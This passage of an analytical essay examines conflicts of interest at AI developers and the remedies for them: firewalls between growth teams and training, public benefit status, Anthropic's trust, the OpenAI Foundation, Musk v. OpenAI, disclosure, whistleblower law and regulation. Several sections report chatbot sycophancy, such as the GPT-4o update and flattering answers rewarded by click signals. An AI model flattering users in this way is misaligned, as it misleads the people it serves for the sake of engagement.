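Philanthropy has a similar problem of scale, except where the money comes from AI companies. Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). At the offering price of $83, they were worth about $70 billion. That could pay for a great deal of independent research, but until the fund sells the shares, its budget depends on Anthropic's share price, as do gifts from staff.

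Alternative funding is more practical for the people who check developers than for the developers, because evaluations and academic studies cost much less than training a leading model.

### Separating commercial staff from training decisions

If a developer must keep its commercial income, it can try to separate the people who pursue that income from decisions about the model. Lange takes a rule for this from fiduciary law. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict, so that its own interest does not affect its judgment. If it can do neither, it must stop the conflicted activity.

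For a chatbot developer, eliminating the conflict would mean no longer earning more when users return. Lange proposes four ways to neutralise it instead:

- Teams responsible for engagement and retention have no authority over training, testing or the rules on when a chatbot should intervene.
- Independent reviewers judge training and tests by users' interests.
- Staff record the reasons for each decision that affects users.
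- Named people inside the company answer for those decisions.

Had these remedies been in place for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the people deciding whether to launch it would have seen the testers' doubts and a measure of sycophancy, but not how often users came back. The growth team could still have studied return visits afterwards. Investigators could also have learned from the written reasons why managers rejected particular fixes.

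Lange doubts that separation will work as well here as in finance. An investment adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, so a firm can keep them apart. In a commercial chatbot, the measure of engagement is closely tied to what training optimises, and current methods struggle to separate the two. Lange concludes that a developer that cannot separate them must stop.

How serious this problem is depends on the signal. A company can leave return visits out of its reward and its launch decisions, but if it leaves out thumbs-up clicks, it also loses information about which answers are helpful. If both teams use the same clicks, a flattering answer still scores well even if the teams never speak to each other. For such signals, the developer needs to correct the training method as well as separate the departments.

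Investment banks have the longest record with such walls. In the 1990s, their analysts advised investors on which companies' shares to buy while their bankers sought business from those same companies. An analyst's praise could help win a company as a client. In 2003, ten large firms settled with American regulators for about $1.4 billion and agreed to give research its own management and budget. The settlement also barred bankers from influencing analysts' pay and analysts from joining pitches for banking business.

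*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Ohad Kadan and colleagues, 2009) found that after the settlement and related rules, analysts whose bank did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares. But they were still reluctant to say anything negative about it, and recommendations in general became less informative. Because several rules changed around the same time, the study cannot show how much the walls contributed.

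The walls also had to be enforced. In 2014 the brokerage regulator FINRA fined ten firms a total of $43.5 million because their analysts had helped them compete for work on a planned share offering by the retailer Toys "R" Us. Some of them had signed the 2003 settlement. An AI developer that built a wall voluntarily would have no such regulator, and staff on both sides would own shares in the same company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recommends that AI companies attend to everyone they pay in equity, not only to conventional shareholders. Companies could start by paying cash instead of equity to the staff who approve releases.

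### Public benefit status

Other remedies change who controls the company or what duties its directors have. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must weigh shareholders' interests against both its public benefit and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and Delaware law governs both companies.

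This status gives directors a defence if shareholders complain that they sacrificed profit for safety. It therefore removes one cause of amoral drift, the belief that the law obliges directors to maximise shareholder value, but it does much less to make them choose safety. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, so a user harmed by a flattering chatbot has no claim under it. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Delaware's courts accept the balance struck by informed and disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

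### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added a second protection, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026 it was electing four of seven, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

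The trust has five seats, four of them filled in October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That matters if directors have to judge whether a test result justifies a delay, because trustees without technical staff would depend on the company to explain the result.

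The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors cannot vote them out. But the trust's original terms allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change it without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rose over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an AI Lab Watch article, objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's shareholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described investors' power to end the trust as a "kill switch".

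Outsiders could not see exactly how Anthropic's trust worked. Shortly before the company's listing, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found nothing in the certificate of incorporation that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The certificate entitled the trust to advance notice of some decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, so that its directors could try to stop them.

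The listing gave more power to the founders. Their 50.1 per cent of the votes comes from a single share held by a company they own, and it lets them elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast those votes. If they cannot agree, the votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The founders' share expires once their company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders have left.

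This structure protects the company from outside investors more than from its founders' financial interests. Each founder owned about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and would still have about $4 billion after fulfilling their pledge to give most of it away. But a founder could give away 98 per cent and keep a say in the controlling vote, so the structure at least lets founders reduce their financial interest without losing power.

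As far as is known, the trust has used its power mostly to appoint directors, and it has not always done so promptly. Jay Kreps, a director it had chosen, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. The trust still had the right to a majority, but its appointees then held only three of the six occupied seats, and the rules at the time let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, break a tie.

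The trust also does not change what suppliers can demand. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A delayed release that lowered revenue could therefore put funding at risk, even though the targets do not set release dates. Directors chosen by the trust would face the same targets as any other directors. Amazon's holding is capped at 12 per cent, but the cap does not reduce its importance as a supplier.

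### The OpenAI Foundation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Under the agreement that followed in October, the nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them.

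The agreement is stricter on safety than ordinary public benefit status. On safety and security questions, the business's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is closer to what Newhouse requires of a fiduciary than a duty to balance several interests would be. A foundation committee can order safeguards and stop a release even if the company's own standards would allow it.

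The people who hold these powers are not fully independent of the business they oversee. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of the business, so they were supervising themselves. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. The attorneys general required the foundation to have, within a year, at least one more director who does not sit on the business's board.

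The foundation also has money at stake because it owns about a quarter of the business. If the business were worth $800 billion, the figure Musk's lawyers gave in 2026, a delay that lowered its value by 10 per cent would cost the foundation $20 billion it could otherwise give away. Its directors might sincerely believe that this money would do more good than the delay, and that kind of reasoning leads to noble cause corruption.

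| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors | The trust elects a majority, and the founders' share decides the rest | The foundation appoints all of them |
| Who chooses the guardians | Existing trustees | Existing foundation directors |
| Guardians' financial interest | The trust's share has no economic rights | The foundation owns about a quarter of the business |
| Who can weaken the arrangement | Founders and employees acting together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The foundation and company, if the attorneys general agree |
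| Known uses of power | Appointing directors | Appointing directors; no known order to stop a release |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but this does not fill the last gap, because the company's own safety chief explained the decision. The nonprofit's best-known use of its power remains the dismissal of Altman, which it reversed within days. If the agreement makes a share offering difficult, a critic quoted by Fortune would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change it. This is speculation, but officials can renegotiate the agreement, so the protection it offers depends on how firmly they resist such requests.

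Both arrangements can block a hostile shareholder, but neither has visibly withstood opposition from a company's own staff, founders and suppliers at once. OpenAI's board faced that combination when it failed in 2023.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Someone who thinks a charity has abandoned its purpose may try to enforce that purpose in court. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued in August 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves by turning the charity's work into a for-profit business.

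In April 2025, Lessig filed a brief in the case for 12 former OpenAI employees. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission, and that the company had used it to recruit staff, who relied on it when choosing where to work. Giving up that control would therefore break a promise as well as change a legal structure. The brief fits Lessig's theory of dependence corruption because it treats control by the nonprofit as OpenAI's intended dependence. The following month, OpenAI dropped its plan to end that control. It credited civic leaders and the attorneys general, so the brief was at most one influence among several.

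After a three-week trial in Oakland in 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims on the ground that he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they answered only the first question on the verdict form. Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach failed under the same time limit.

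Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment led OpenAI to remove its caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed to earlier dates, including the end of his direct donations in 2017 and the start of the for-profit business in 2019. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding that Musk had sued too late. She said substantial evidence supported the finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

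Neither the verdict nor any other court ruling has settled whether OpenAI kept to its mission or abandoned it. OpenAI's lawyers said the donations had come without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google. Musk's lawyer compared the result to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

The case also shows why gradual change is hard to challenge in court. A donor who sues after the first small step may have too little evidence of harm, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to sue. Musk was also an awkward plaintiff because he owned a competing AI company. State attorneys general are better placed to enforce a charity's purpose. They secured changes to OpenAI's structure without a trial, though they can settle for less than critics want.

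### Disclosure

Disclosure is cheaper than restructuring a company, and laws often rely on it. Whether it helps depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested disclosure to the person receiving advice in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent each participant a suggestion. Some advisers earned more if the participant's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

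| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Participants who learned of the conflict discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset how much the advisers had raised it. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected participants to discount their advice. They may also have felt freer to mislead people they had warned.

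*The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), a later paper by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. The pressure weakened when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

These experiments used human advisers, and users may worry less about offending a chatbot. A chatbot also cannot decide to exaggerate because the company has published a notice, although the company might make it flatter users more once it had warned them. The finding that people discount biased advice too little is more likely to apply to chatbots. A user who reads "this company benefits if you keep talking" cannot calculate from that label how much less to believe an answer.

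Having to disclose a conflict of interest can discourage people from accepting one, if they know about the requirement beforehand. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. A developer that had to publish the weight it gave to users' clicks, or the share of managers' bonuses that depended on daily use, might similarly reduce both. Researchers, journalists and regulators are best able to use those figures because they can compare companies and follow changes over time, which most users cannot do.

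### Protecting staff who speak out

Employees know things that a company leaves out of its disclosures. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent. Most of the employees whose names became known were fired, resigned under pressure or had their jobs changed significantly.

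Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can often claim part of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

AI companies can use employees' shares to penalise critics. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released former staff from the promises.

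California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who warn about danger only if they are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. The largest developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company. The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in the US Congress in 2025 to protect AI whistleblowers nationally.

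California's protection is narrow. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. An employee who revealed that managers had rejected a fix for sycophancy because it reduced daily use would probably have to rely on other laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. Because institutional corruption is often lawful, the employees best able to expose it may have little protection.

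### Rules that bind every developer

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Common rules can remove the penalty for acting alone, but only if they require the same safeguards of every company and make it unprofitable to avoid those safeguards.

| Rules | Main requirements | Maximum penalty | Common minimum for safeguards |
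|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |
| EU, since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, in general terms |
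| US federal | No statute requires safety testing; developers have agreed to some government tests | None under those agreements | No |

California's law requires developers to keep the promises in their published frameworks, which makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. A developer that changes its framework significantly must publish its reasons within 30 days. But each developer writes its own framework and can choose to promise little. The law also penalises a company for breaking a strict promise but not for replacing it with a looser one. This is similar to the perverse incentive Williams and Freund found in Anthropic's old policy.

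The penalties are also small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Suppose skipping a safeguard lets a developer release a model six weeks earlier and earn an extra $500 million, and regulators have a 50 per cent chance of finding out. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make skipping the safeguard unprofitable. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, so it would have to count more than a thousand violations to reach that amount. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be about $2 billion at Anthropic's current rate of revenue.

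The European Union comes closest to removing the disadvantage developers face when they act alone. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks, regardless of what they have promised, and lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a model. But "reduce" leaves much room for argument, and a code of practice that companies helped to shape fills in many of the details. The duties also apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so they do less to address dangers inside a laboratory, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

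American federal policy could reduce even the existing legal pressure on AI developers. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A single national rule would be better than many state ones if it set a real minimum standard, but a rule that only overrode state laws would remove the little protection a cautious developer has from careless rivals.

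### Entrenchment and capture

Rules can also help the companies they are meant to control. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A requirement that costs $20 million a year would be a minor expense for OpenAI but would put a startup with $15 million of revenue out of business.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut the number of outside technology firms they used by 15 per cent soon after the European privacy law of 2018 took effect. The market for those services became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google's relative share grew. The study measured short-term effects on advertising and web tools, so it suggests that regulating AI could also concentrate the market but doesn't establish that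 it would.

Lawmakers can reduce this danger by exempting small companies. California's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with exceptionally large amounts of computing power. A small company could still build a dangerous model if computing became cheap enough, but the exemption addresses the complaint that the act was written for incumbents.

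An exemption does nothing to prevent weak rules, the kind of capture that Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared most. Regulators need technical staff, but developers can offer higher pay, and a regulator's staff may hope to work for those developers later. If developers funded a regulator through fees in return for fast decisions, it could face the deadline problems that Carpenter and colleagues found in drug approvals. Funding from a general levy, a waiting period before staff can join a company they regulated, and public reasons for each decision would all help.

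The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to design rules carefully, but it does not favour self-regulation, because a developer that writes its own safety policy already controls the rules meant to constrain it.

### Matching remedies to dependences

The grades below describe how well the evidence supports each remedy in any field. Hardly any of it comes from AI companies.

| Dependence | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
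|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | Cap their share of revenue and keep sales staff away from training | Moderate: comparisons of publications, but no test in chatbots |
| Users' return visits | Exclude retention figures from training and launch decisions | Moderate: walls at investment banks changed recommendations but left some bias |
| Investors | Let a trust or foundation choose directors | Weak: it can block takeovers, but OpenAI's board could not withstand staff and Microsoft |
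| Cloud and chip suppliers | Use several suppliers and refuse funding tied to revenue or release dates | Weak: plausible, but without a direct test |
| Employees' shares | Pay staff who approve releases in cash and protect those who speak out | Moderate for whistleblowing, weak for changes in pay |
| Evaluators' fees and access | Assign evaluators at random, pay them from a pool and recheck their work | Strong: a randomised experiment in Gujarat, though AI risks are harder to measure than smoke |
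| Government contracts | Limit any one agency's share of revenue | Weak: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a single case |
| Market share that careless rivals could take | Set a common minimum with penalties larger than the gain from breaking it | Moderate: the reasoning is strong, but AI laws are too new to show results |
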